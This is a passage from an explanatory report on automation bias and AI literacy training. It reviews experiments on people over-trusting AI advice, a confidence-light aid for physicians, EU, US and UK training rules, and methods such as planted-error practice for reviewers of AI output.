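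*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could always decline to answer, an option that most experiments leave out. They were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

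In the fourth experiment, of 843 people, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know." Every question included a reminder of these rules.

| | Said "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average winnings over six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% | |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% | −3 cents |
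| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% | |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% | −36 cents |

Payment changed how people used the AI. They asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. They also admitted ignorance more often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. Based on the other columns, people with the AI would have lost about 36 cents on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

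In the next study, the advice appeared automatically, and the pattern was similar. Payment raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to 7%. Without AI, paid participants declined to answer 39% of the questions.

Participants may have relied on the AI because they underestimated the chance that it was wrong, rather than because they had no interest in finding out. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Several leading chatbots got most of the six questions right when the researchers tried them, so people used to such chatbots had some reason to expect a correct answer, and they got no feedback to correct that expectation. In an earlier study, the AI also raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale,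 which would make declining to answer seem pointless.

The small effect of payment is consistent with this. In the checking rule, payment raises L, the cost of an error, but a higher L makes little difference to someone who thinks an error very unlikely. Ten cents is also a small incentive, and a physician has far stronger reasons to be right. Marcoccia and colleagues name AI literacy as a possible but untested remedy. A lesson could in principle correct a false belief about p that payment doesn't change, but it would have to cover where this kind of AI fails, and few courses are likely to cover details as specific as the colour of cartoon turtles.

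### A traffic light for each recommendation

A tool can flag doubtful answers as they appear, as an alternative to teaching people in advance which ones to doubt. The Lahore team tried this in its third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The team gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups got the errors, but one group also saw two cues.

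The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, shown at the top of the panel to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating and a coloured light for the particular case. Lahore University of Management Sciences explains in the trial's registration how the team planned to produce the light. Three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour:

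- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical test questions.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models are 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT gets 90% of the test questions right. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 70%, the average is 85% and the light is red. If they rate it at 98%, 95% and 92%, the average is 95% and the light is orange. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning.

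Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher. The improvement could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, so the cues probably help, but the trial does not show that the benefit is large. The score covers all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so physicians would have lost points for rejecting good advice. This is a fairer test than counting only the errors that people catch, although suspicion still helps more when half the advice is wrong than it would in a clinic.

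If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points each. If only one recommendation in 20 were faulty, the same cues would raise the average score by less than 1 point. The cues might still be worthwhile, because a physician can check a light in a second or two and a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The light probably contributed more, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which recommendation is wrong. An equally general reminder to be sceptical changed very little in the Paderborn experiments.

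Planted errors may also be easier for a language model to spot than natural ones. When researchers alter a recommendation, the rating models can compare it with what they would have written. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, another copy of the same model may make the same mistake and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters in the planned design was GPT-5.1, from the same generation as the ChatGPT whose advice the physicians saw. The other two raters reduce this problem only if they make different mistakes.

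### When the aid itself is wrong

People who follow a signal depend on its accuracy, just as they do when they follow an AI. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, in which 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help. Each of the AI's recommendations came with a confidence score. Some scores were badly calibrated, and others were well calibrated, meaning that recommendations with a score of 80%, for example, would be right about 80% of the time.

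Advice with well-calibrated scores improved people's accuracy by 20%, while advice with badly calibrated scores improved it by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong recommendations when the score was high and to reject correct ones when a badly calibrated score was low.

Citations carry a similar risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology an AI that cited medical sources. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

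When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one of the AI's sources supported its answer, the AI was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But apparent support from a source also made the AI's wrong answers more persuasive. When physicians had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

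Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would seem well supported. A physician who was unsure of her own answer may have been more likely both to find a source convincing and to change her mind. Still, these physicians looked at the sources, as many courses teach people to do, so the result is a reason for caution about that advice.

The way an AI presents its reasoning also affects whether professionals catch its errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists in which step-by-step explanations improved diagnoses most, while lists of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. This is possibly because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, whereas a list gives them little to check. That would fit the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced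 overreliance only when they made checking easier. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a review of 45 studies, also reports that explanations can increase trust in both right and wrong recommendations.

### How far aids can replace training

The physicians' results support part of the third view, which holds that the task and the tool matter more than training. Physicians were still vulnerable to planted errors after twenty hours of lessons, and two on-screen cues improved the scores of physicians who had already had lessons. On-screen warnings also worked better than training pages in the phishing drills.

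The checking rule suggests why. A general lesson about AI errors raises p for every output, while a good signal raises it for some outputs and lowers it for the others. Suppose 10 of the purchasing employee's 100 reports contain a serious error. Checking them all takes 300 minutes and lets 1.6 errors through. Suppose also that a light turns red on 8 of the 10 faulty reports and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Almost half of the red reports contain an error, so checking one takes 3 minutes and saves about 15 on average. Checking any other report saves less than a minute.

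| What she does | Reports checked | Errors that get through | Minutes lost to checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 100 | 1.6 | 380 |
| Checks only red reports, good signal | 17 | 2.9 | 195 |
| Checks only red reports, useless signal | 17 | 6.9 | 397 |

The good signal halves the time she loses, although slightly more errors get through than if she checked everything. In the last row, the light turns red on 17 reports at random. She works as before and feels just as protected, but more than twice as many errors reach her firm's suppliers and accounts. She could discover this only by checking some reports that were not red.

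With a signal, physicians therefore have to judge how much to trust the signal instead of the AI, and that may be an easier problem to solve. The company that runs the tool can test a traffic light on thousands of cases with known answers, which no individual physician could do. But someone has to repeat the test when the model changes, and the light can't warn physicians about errors that none of the rating models detect.

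The third Lahore trial also doesn't show that aids make training unnecessary. Everyone who saw the lights had already learned about AI, and untrained physicians might have ignored the lights or obeyed them blindly. Researchers would need four groups to compare the two approaches: training alone, the aid alone, both, and neither. Until someone runs that trial, the evidence for aids is limited to what they added to training.

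People probably also need some instruction in using them, because a red light could be misread. In the example with ratings of 95%, 90% and 70%, the light is red, but the recommendation would be right 85% of the time if the ratings were accurate. A physician who took red to mean "wrong" would therefore reject mostly good advice. The light is intended to prompt another look at the test results.

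## What laws and workplace programmes ask for

The physicians in Lahore had 20 hours of AI training, some of it on how to judge AI's answers. Most workers get much less, and governments and employers decide what it covers. Lessons in prompting may make people hastier, as the overview for BCG's consultants seems to have done, so it matters how a programme divides its time between getting results from AI and checking them.

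### The EU's duty to train staff

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required AI literacy training of some kind since 2 February 2025. Article 4 applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them in their work. The original wording, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI for them. The article did not define a sufficient level.

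The EU has since weakened this duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 4 from 27 July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The duty covers the same organisations as before, and they must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. The European Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

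According to the regulation, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. But training is not voluntary. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an obligation of means, so an employer must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. If the purchasing employee worked in the EU, her two-hour course would probably meet this duty, whether or not she could find the wrong delivery cost afterwards. The old wording also required only best efforts, but "a sufficient level" implied that somebody should check what the staff had learned.

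Neither version mentions checking outputs. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that advises firms on Article 4, outlines a possible course in its guidance page *AI Literacy*. The course would start with the basics and history of AI, the main technologies, and general opportunities and risks. Later stages would cover the firm's legal role, the systems it uses and lessons for particular jobs. Those job-specific lessons could include practice in finding errors, but the page doesn't suggest this.

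The Bundesnetzagentur also advises employers to record what they taught, how long it took and who took part, and to evaluate regularly whether the training met its objectives. That is sensible, but employers choose the objectives, so one that aimed for full attendance could meet its objective even if nobody learned to check a table.

The best argument for a legal duty is that AI errors often harm people outside the firm. An employer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing those errors. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, which gives employers a reason to consider outsiders too. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the decision to keep Article 4, although AI Campus offers courses and so has an interest in keeping it. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to hold firms responsible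 for AI errors, but a weaker reason to require courses without specifying what they should teach, since some courses that researchers have tested achieved very little.

### A duty to stay aware of automation bias

Article 14 covers the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A chatbot that compares suppliers for a private firm would not normally be one of them, but a system that shortlists job applicants would. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable a recruiter who oversees it "to remain aware" that she may rely on its output automatically or too much. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

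The Digital Omnibus kept this wording but delayed its application to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruiter in a private firm could therefore keep using an unchanged system from 2026 without Article 14 ever applying to it.

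Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. Psychologists mostly understand the bias as a problem of attention, and its causes include tiredness, workload and task complexity. A recruiter who knows all about the bias still can't read 200 applications properly if she has to approve them by five o'clock. The 2010 review of automation research concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and in the Paderborn experiments a reminder to stay sceptical changed almost nothing.

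However, awareness can also come from the software itself, because providers control what appears on the screen. The Lahore team's on-screen cues improved physicians' scores. Laux and Ruschemeier describe similar ideas for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts, such as reminders in the software, a slower pace and simpler tasks. A provider that built such features into its shortlisting system would help the recruiter more than one that added a paragraph to the manual.

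Still, a provider can't control how many applications the recruiter's employer gives her. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the two articles together, which would require employers to deal with the causes of bias they control. Their reading is plausible, but no court can settle it soon because Article 26 is subject to the same delay.

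It would also be hard to prove that anyone had broken the rule. One bad decision could be an ordinary mistake, so a court would normally need evidence from many decisions, and would have to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier show the difficulty with an example from Langer and colleagues. A provider promises that its system will select every group of applicants at least 80% as often as the most successful group. The system then picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men:

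0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

That is below the promised 80%, but one more woman on the list would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who approves the list may have followed the system blindly or reasonably decided that a difference of one person means little. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts would, for now, have to rely on experts, who could look at how the employer organised the work and at time stamps. A long run of approvals a few seconds apart would suggest that the recruiter was following the system blindly.

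Another problem is that the Act covers only one of the two ways to go wrong. It omits algorithm aversion, people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore encourage overseers to reject too much of a system's advice. The recruiter would then be like Ruth after her course, more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. Lawmakers may have accepted this to keep people in charge, but applicants whom the system had rightly recommended would be among those harmed.

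Despite these criticisms, Laux and Ruschemeier want to keep the duty. They read Article 14 as much more demanding than Article 4 because it requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that a warning that changes nothing would not comply. But they see a considerable risk that providers will treat Article 14 as a duty to notify people, which would be cheaper. They would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

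Some systems may also fall outside Article 14 because providers judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. A system used in a sensitive area such as education is not high-risk if, for example, it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. But a teacher who has finished marking an essay might still change the mark after seeing the AI's, which is the problem Article 14 is supposed to address.

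### The American framework

The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued its AI literacy framework on 13 February as voluntary guidance for employers, colleges and training providers. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* (2026) notes that the framework contains no new regulatory requirements or protections for workers.

The framework divides AI literacy into five areas: understanding AI, exploring its uses, directing it, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. To evaluate outputs, workers should check facts, look for gaps and faulty logic, and ask whether the output does what they need. To use AI responsibly, they should check more carefully when the stakes are higher and remember that they remain responsible for work they produce with it. In the checking rule, both of these lessons about responsible use could raise L, which is how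 bad a worker considers a missed error to be.

The U.S. Department of Labor is less thorough about how people should practise checking. It says that workers learn about AI by using it on real tasks, and suggests that they try good and bad prompts, get feedback and compare AI-written work with work by people. The comparison may well reveal errors, but none of the suggested activities involves finding a known error, so people might never discover which kinds they miss. If people learn mostly what they practise, as on the skid courses, a programme could cover all five areas and still mainly teach people to write good prompts.

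The framework also encourages people to use AI more. It advises workers to start with routine tasks such as summarising reports, and to explore tools for their own industry "as confidence grows". It recommends training some employees as informal sources of "support and enthusiasm" for their colleagues. Encouraging use is reasonable if people are missing out on useful tools, but people who use AI more also have more errors to catch.

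### The British benchmark and its badge

Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) sets out six skills for the government's national training programme. Four are mainly about getting results: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, automating simple work and adjusting a tool to improve its output. The fifth is understanding the risks. The sixth, analysing information with AI, includes checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors. Understanding how AI models work is not one of the six skills.

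Skills England, the government body for skills, says that the first two skills help people feel confident, "meaning they are more likely to use AI in work". The UK government states the same aim in *Free AI training for all*. It wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and cites research in which only 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. By the definition used here, the training is largely a fluency programme. People who reject correct AI advice might still benefit from more confidence in AI, but confidence helps only if people can also tell when the advice is wrong.

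The government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030 through free online courses, some taking less than 20 minutes. A 20-minute course that gave each skill equal time would spend just over three minutes on the one that includes checking outputs. Even the two-hour French workshop did not clearly make pupils better at telling good prompts from poor ones.

People who complete a course covering all six skills receive a virtual badge. Skills England says employers can take the badge as a sign that its holder uses simple AI tools safely and well. But completing a course doesn't show this unless the course tests whether people can find errors. Without such a test, the badge is a poor reason for a manager to stop rereading someone's reports.

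The table sorts the three official documents by the kinds of teaching they describe.

| | How AI works | Getting results | Checking outputs | How employers or trainers record success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German guidance on Article 4 | Basics, history and technologies | Opportunities and examples of use | Not named; covers risks in general | Records of content, length and participants; evaluation against the firm's own objectives |
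| American framework | One of five areas | Two of five areas | One of five areas, and part of responsible use | Each programme decides; should look for practical, transferable skills |
| British benchmark | Not named | Four of six skills | Part of one skill; another covers risks | A badge for completing a course |

None of these laws or programmes asks trainers to count the errors people catch or the correct outputs they reject. The UK government's June 2026 *Employer guide* describes good AI training as practical, reachable, integrated, modular, expandable and sustainable. These principles cover how employers plan, deliver and update a course, so a course could meet all six without making people better at checking what AI tells them.

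Some workplaces go further than the benchmark. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) describes an organisation that introduced an AI tool for complex regulatory submissions and built its training around it. Staff learned on real projects, with continuing help from the provider, and were taught how to interpret and check the outputs. This seems more promising than a general course, because people who work on the same kind of document every week can learn which mistakes the tool tends to make in it.

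### Courses from companies

Technology companies supply much of the British training. The programme's founding partners include Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Salesforce, all of which sell AI products. They have an obvious interest in teaching people to use AI more, and some interest in teaching them to check its output, since customers embarrassed by an AI error may stop paying for the product.

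It is hard to tell from these companies' accounts of their success which kind of teaching they provide. The UK government reported in January 2026 that the programme had delivered one million courses since the previous June. The 11 founding partners calculated that figure themselves, and it counts courses, so a person who took three may be counted three times. Microsoft said it had trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK. These figures measure the training's reach, but not whether it made people overconfident.

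Anthropic's material gives more attention to checking, for example in its checklist exercise. Its *AI Fluency Index* also measures more than the number of users, but it counts how often people question or check an answer, not how many errors they find. Someone who asks Claude "are you sure?" after every answer could score well on questioning its reasoning and still accept a wrong delivery cost.

Usage figures can be more misleading than attendance figures. If a firm judged its course by how many reports employees write with AI, it would count the purchasing employee as a success, even though doubling her AI reports after a course led her to let more errors through.

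### How many workers have had training

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) suggests that some employees are using AI tools independently of their employer. It found that 35% of firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. In a separate survey, 55% of working people said they used AI for work or education. The two surveys measure different things, and some of the 55% may use AI only for study. But if employees do use AI without their employer knowing, the employer is unlikely to train them to check it.

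Official figures on training are much narrower. Among firms that said a lack of AI expertise had held them back, about 62% reported training or retraining their staff. That figure leaves out firms that saw no problem with their expertise. Firms with 100 to 249 employees were particularly likely to report a lack of expertise, but only about 18% of them did. If 62% of those trained their staff, that would be about 11% of all firms of that size, though the true share could be much higher because other firms may have trained people too. UKTN's *UK businesses 'use AI to support staff, not replace them'* (2026) also reports from the ONS data that firms were three times more likely to retrain employees to work with AI than to replace them or cut jobs. These figures count firms, not workers, so a firm that retrained a few specialists would count as much as one that retrained everyone.

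Private surveys do estimate the share of workers who have had AI training, but companies with something to sell paid for them. The Access Group, which sells business software, commissioned a YouGov survey and presents it in *Study indicates Britain's workforce is winging it with AI in the workplace* (2026). Sim, in *AI Training Not a Priority, Despite Skills Gap*, reports that 44% of employees in that survey used AI at work, and only 19% of those had taken relevant training. The consultancy Hable found that 32% of workers had received training or resources, according to Workplace Journal's *Most workers confident using AI but lack formal training, finds Hable* (2026).

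Other surveys give much higher figures. IT Brief UK's *UK tech workers demand better AI training from employers* (2026) reports that 58% of technology workers surveyed by the recruitment firm La Fosse had received formal training. Sim's *UK Faces "AI Skills Crisis" with 40% of Workforce Receiving No Training* reports that 40% of employees surveyed by Strive Training, which sells courses, had received none, implying that about 60% had received some.

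Much of the range from 19% to 60% probably comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked about. For example, a link to a help page might count as "resources" but not as a course. None of these figures shows whether people learned to check anything, so they are weak evidence even of how many people have had training that could make them more careful.

The surveys differ even more on confidence. Three in five workers told Hable that they felt confident using AI tools, while the government's figure was 21%. If Hable's figures are right, at least 28% of workers felt confident without having received any training or resources, so an AI course may reach many people who are already sure of themselves.

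## How to train people so that trust matches reliability

A course meant to match people's trust to a tool's reliability has to let them practice finding the tool's failures, and then measure how well they do. Badges and attendance records don't show whether anyone can find a wrong delivery cost. Much of the evidence on practice in finding failures predates chatbots and comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated spacecraft or aircraft with an automatic adviser that was sometimes wrong.

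### Practising on the tool's failures

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students look after the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an automatic aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half the students then practised with an aid that worked perfectly, and the other half with one that missed two of the ten practice faults. An experimenter made sure the second group knew about the misses.

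In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults during practice. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students ordered the wrong repair, regardless of their training.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but were no more watchful when the aid reported no fault. Practice seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they practised on. A purchasing employee who has learned to spot wrong delivery costs may therefore still overlook a supplier that the chatbot left out.

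A single failure can change behaviour. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* (2010) used a similar simulation with 88 students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of their session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. The early failure also lowered students' trust in the aid. Their trust recovered slowly but did not reach the level of those who had seen no failure.

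Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. Four of those five apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. This is another reason to ask people what they found rather than treat clicks on sources as proof of checking.

A lesson about automation bias may also help. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs. An aid announced events and told them what to do. It gave six wrong instructions, each contradicted by gauges or a map that the students knew to be accurate, and failed to announce six other events. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them.

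People who had the lesson followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 among those who were told only that they could check. Telling people that they must check made no clear difference, and neither did adding a second crew member or showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen. The lesson's effect gives some support to the EU's idea that overseers should be aware of automation bias. It also qualifies the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training can't prevent the bias. The lesson cut these errors by about a third, but people still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

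| What people got | Problems the aid failed to report | Wrong advice from the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed faults in practice (Bahner and colleagues) | 18% overlooked the first one, compared with 80% after a warning alone | No difference |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Not tested | 5% followed it, compared with 20% |
| A lesson on automation bias (Skitka) | No difference | 2.6 of 6 instructions followed, compared with 3.8 |
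| An order to check everything (Skitka) | No difference | No clear difference |

Nothing in the table reduced both kinds of error. The experiments were small, used students rather than professional operators, and tested them soon after training. In a later experiment, 45 people trained on a simulated plant and took a test a week later. Those who had practised with missed faults were again very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test.

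The experiments don't settle whether people became more discerning or only more suspicious. Skitka, for example, counted how often people followed wrong instructions, but did not compare how often trained and untrained people ignored correct ones.

### Learning who was right

On the simulated spacecraft, the fault remained after a wrong repair, so people could soon discover their mistake. The purchasing employee rarely hears about the errors she misses, but training can supply that feedback by having people answer a question, see the AI's answer, decide which to keep and then learn which answer was right.

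In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this sequence with a chatbot. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot and answered again. The chatbot argued for whichever answer the researchers had chosen. Some people learned the correct answer after each discussion, while others got no feedback.

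With feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people who talked to the unreliable AI had not learned to resist it. People therefore may not learn how reliable a chatbot is by using it, if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

Four rounds of feedback did not teach people enough, though. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question. Each student had felt unsure about that question, which probably made persuasion easier. Many followed the AI even though they knew it was often wrong, as students said in a survey afterwards.

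Feedback also seems to have taught students how far to trust the AI in general, but not which of its answers to trust. On the fifth question, across all the groups, the AI persuaded 82% of students when it argued for the wrong answer and 76% when it argued for the right one. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell right advice from wrong, was around zero. Before any advice, the students scored no better than guessing, and the feedback showed them only which answer was correct. A trainer who explains what gave an error away might do more to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, particularly people who know the work.

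Feedback can also lower trust too far. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to name the city in a photograph with help from an AI that showed a confidence score. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its scores averaged 70% for some people, 80% for others and 60% for the rest. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI, whose scores averaged 80%, recognised without help that the scores were too high.

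In a second experiment, another 126 people were told during practice whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or about right. They also learned after each photograph whether the answer was correct, and saw the AI's overall results at the end. This time, 74% recognised the overconfident AI. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final answers did not improve significantly.

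Participants had reason to correct the AI's confidence scores, but they also lost trust in its answers. Those who learned that it was overconfident rated its predictions as less trustworthy, although it was right exactly as often as before. Those who learned that it was underconfident did the same, even though they had reason to trust its scores more. Trainers could instead teach people how to correct the scores, for example by expecting the AI to be right about 70% of the time when it gives a score of 80%. Nobody in the experiment practised this, so whether it would work is unknown.

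People need an accurate view of their own ability as well, because they have to compare it with the AI's. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, had 732 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. The measure of overconfidence was

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers right

Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 70% of the time is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence was one standard deviation closer to their accuracy gained 20% more from the AI's help. People who knew they were bad at the task gained the most.

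Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned the AI's help, but did not train anyone to judge their own ability or tell them how they were doing. People with accurate beliefs about themselves may also differ in other ways. Koch cites an experiment in which better-calibrated self-confidence led to more rational use of AI advice, and another in which people who overrated themselves rejected advice they should have taken. These studies make it reasonable to include self-assessment in training, though there is little evidence that people can learn it and retain it.

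### Planting errors in real work

Airport screeners get a version of this training while they work. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and measures how many its screeners spot (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). US clinical laboratories must similarly process samples with known results alongside patients' samples, without being told those results.

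Real weapons are so rare that a supervisor could wait years to learn whether a screener would notice one. Rarity also makes people miss more. Tiredness and boredom contribute, but even a perfectly alert person would miss a larger share of rare errors if she set her threshold sensibly. Suppose the purchasing employee can tell faulty reports from sound ones with a d′ of 1.96, and a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The formula for the best threshold then gives these results:

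| Share of reports with an error | Errors she catches | Sound reports she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 30% |
| 7% | 80% | 13% |
| 2% | 57% | 4% |

Her skill is the same in every row. When errors are common, a slight doubt is usually worth acting on. But when only 2% of reports contain an error, the same doubt is nearly always a false alarm, so she learns to ignore it and misses a larger share of the errors.

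Planted errors make errors more common, which lowers her threshold again. This helps if her threshold had drifted too high, but it can also teach her a false error rate. Suppose 2 of her 100 reports contain a real error and her firm plants errors in 5 more. If she adapts to the resulting 7% error rate, she catches about half a real error more per 100 reports but needlessly rejects about nine more reports. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra rejections do more harm than the extra catches prevent. The firm should therefore plant few errors, reveal each one as soon as she has made her decision, and tell her the tool's real error rate.

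A lower opinion of the tool may not make her more watchful. In another of Skitka's experiments, users thought an aid announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed, on average, 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while people who worked without an aid missed 0.2. If planted errors help, it may be because people keep looking for them, an effect the calculation above leaves out.

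The method has hardly been tested on AI outputs. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI companies have begun to plant flaws to test their automated monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag. In the Lahore trials, physicians encountered planted errors in a single session, not over months of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also used a single session, in which people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing projects. They judged the projects with planted errors less accurately than those without.

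People take extra care when they suspect a test, which skews measurements but helps in training, because an employee who thinks any report might contain a planted error has a reason to read them all. The employer has to record every planted error and remove it in time, or a wrong delivery cost planted as an exercise could end up in a real order.

### Answering before looking

Someone who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's will notice if she switches to the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and related methods, known as cognitive forcing, in 2021. The methods reduced overreliance compared with only showing people explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

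Answering first can also make people stick to their own mistakes, as happened in the datasets Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Someone who overrates her own ability could do worse with this method than without it.

Hiding the AI's answer entirely has a similar drawback. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) had people help with 122 questions on which an AI was unsure. Some saw the AI's two most likely answers, while others answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. Seeing the answers helped people where the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help where it was wrong. People who worked on the parts showed less sign of overreliance. But they were 25 percentage points less accurate than people who saw the answers where the AI was right, and not significantly more accurate where it was wrong.

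How accurately people judge AI output also depends on the kind of thinking a method requires. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people judged the AI's work most accurately when the method focused on assumptions. With a "what if" method, they were less accurate on average than with no method, though not all the differences in overreliance were statistically significant.

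For the purchasing employee, writing a full answer of her own would mean writing the supplier report herself, which would make the chatbot pointless. She could instead spend a minute per report noting which suppliers should appear and roughly what delivery should cost. That adds up to 100 minutes over 100 reports, so if each missed error loses her 50 minutes, the notes have to prevent two errors to save as much time as they take. In the earlier example, 1.6 errors got through when she checked every report and 8 when she skimmed, so the notes could save her time only if she skims.

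### A programme for people who review AI output

No one has tested all these methods together. For example, an employer could combine them as follows to train 60 employees who review supplier reports written by a chatbot.

1. **Collect real errors.** A specialist compares several hundred past reports with the price lists and keeps pages that contain an error. They should include wrong figures, missing suppliers and recommendations that don't follow from the table, because practice on one kind of error may not help with another. The specialist also makes a corrected copy of each page, and no employee sees both.
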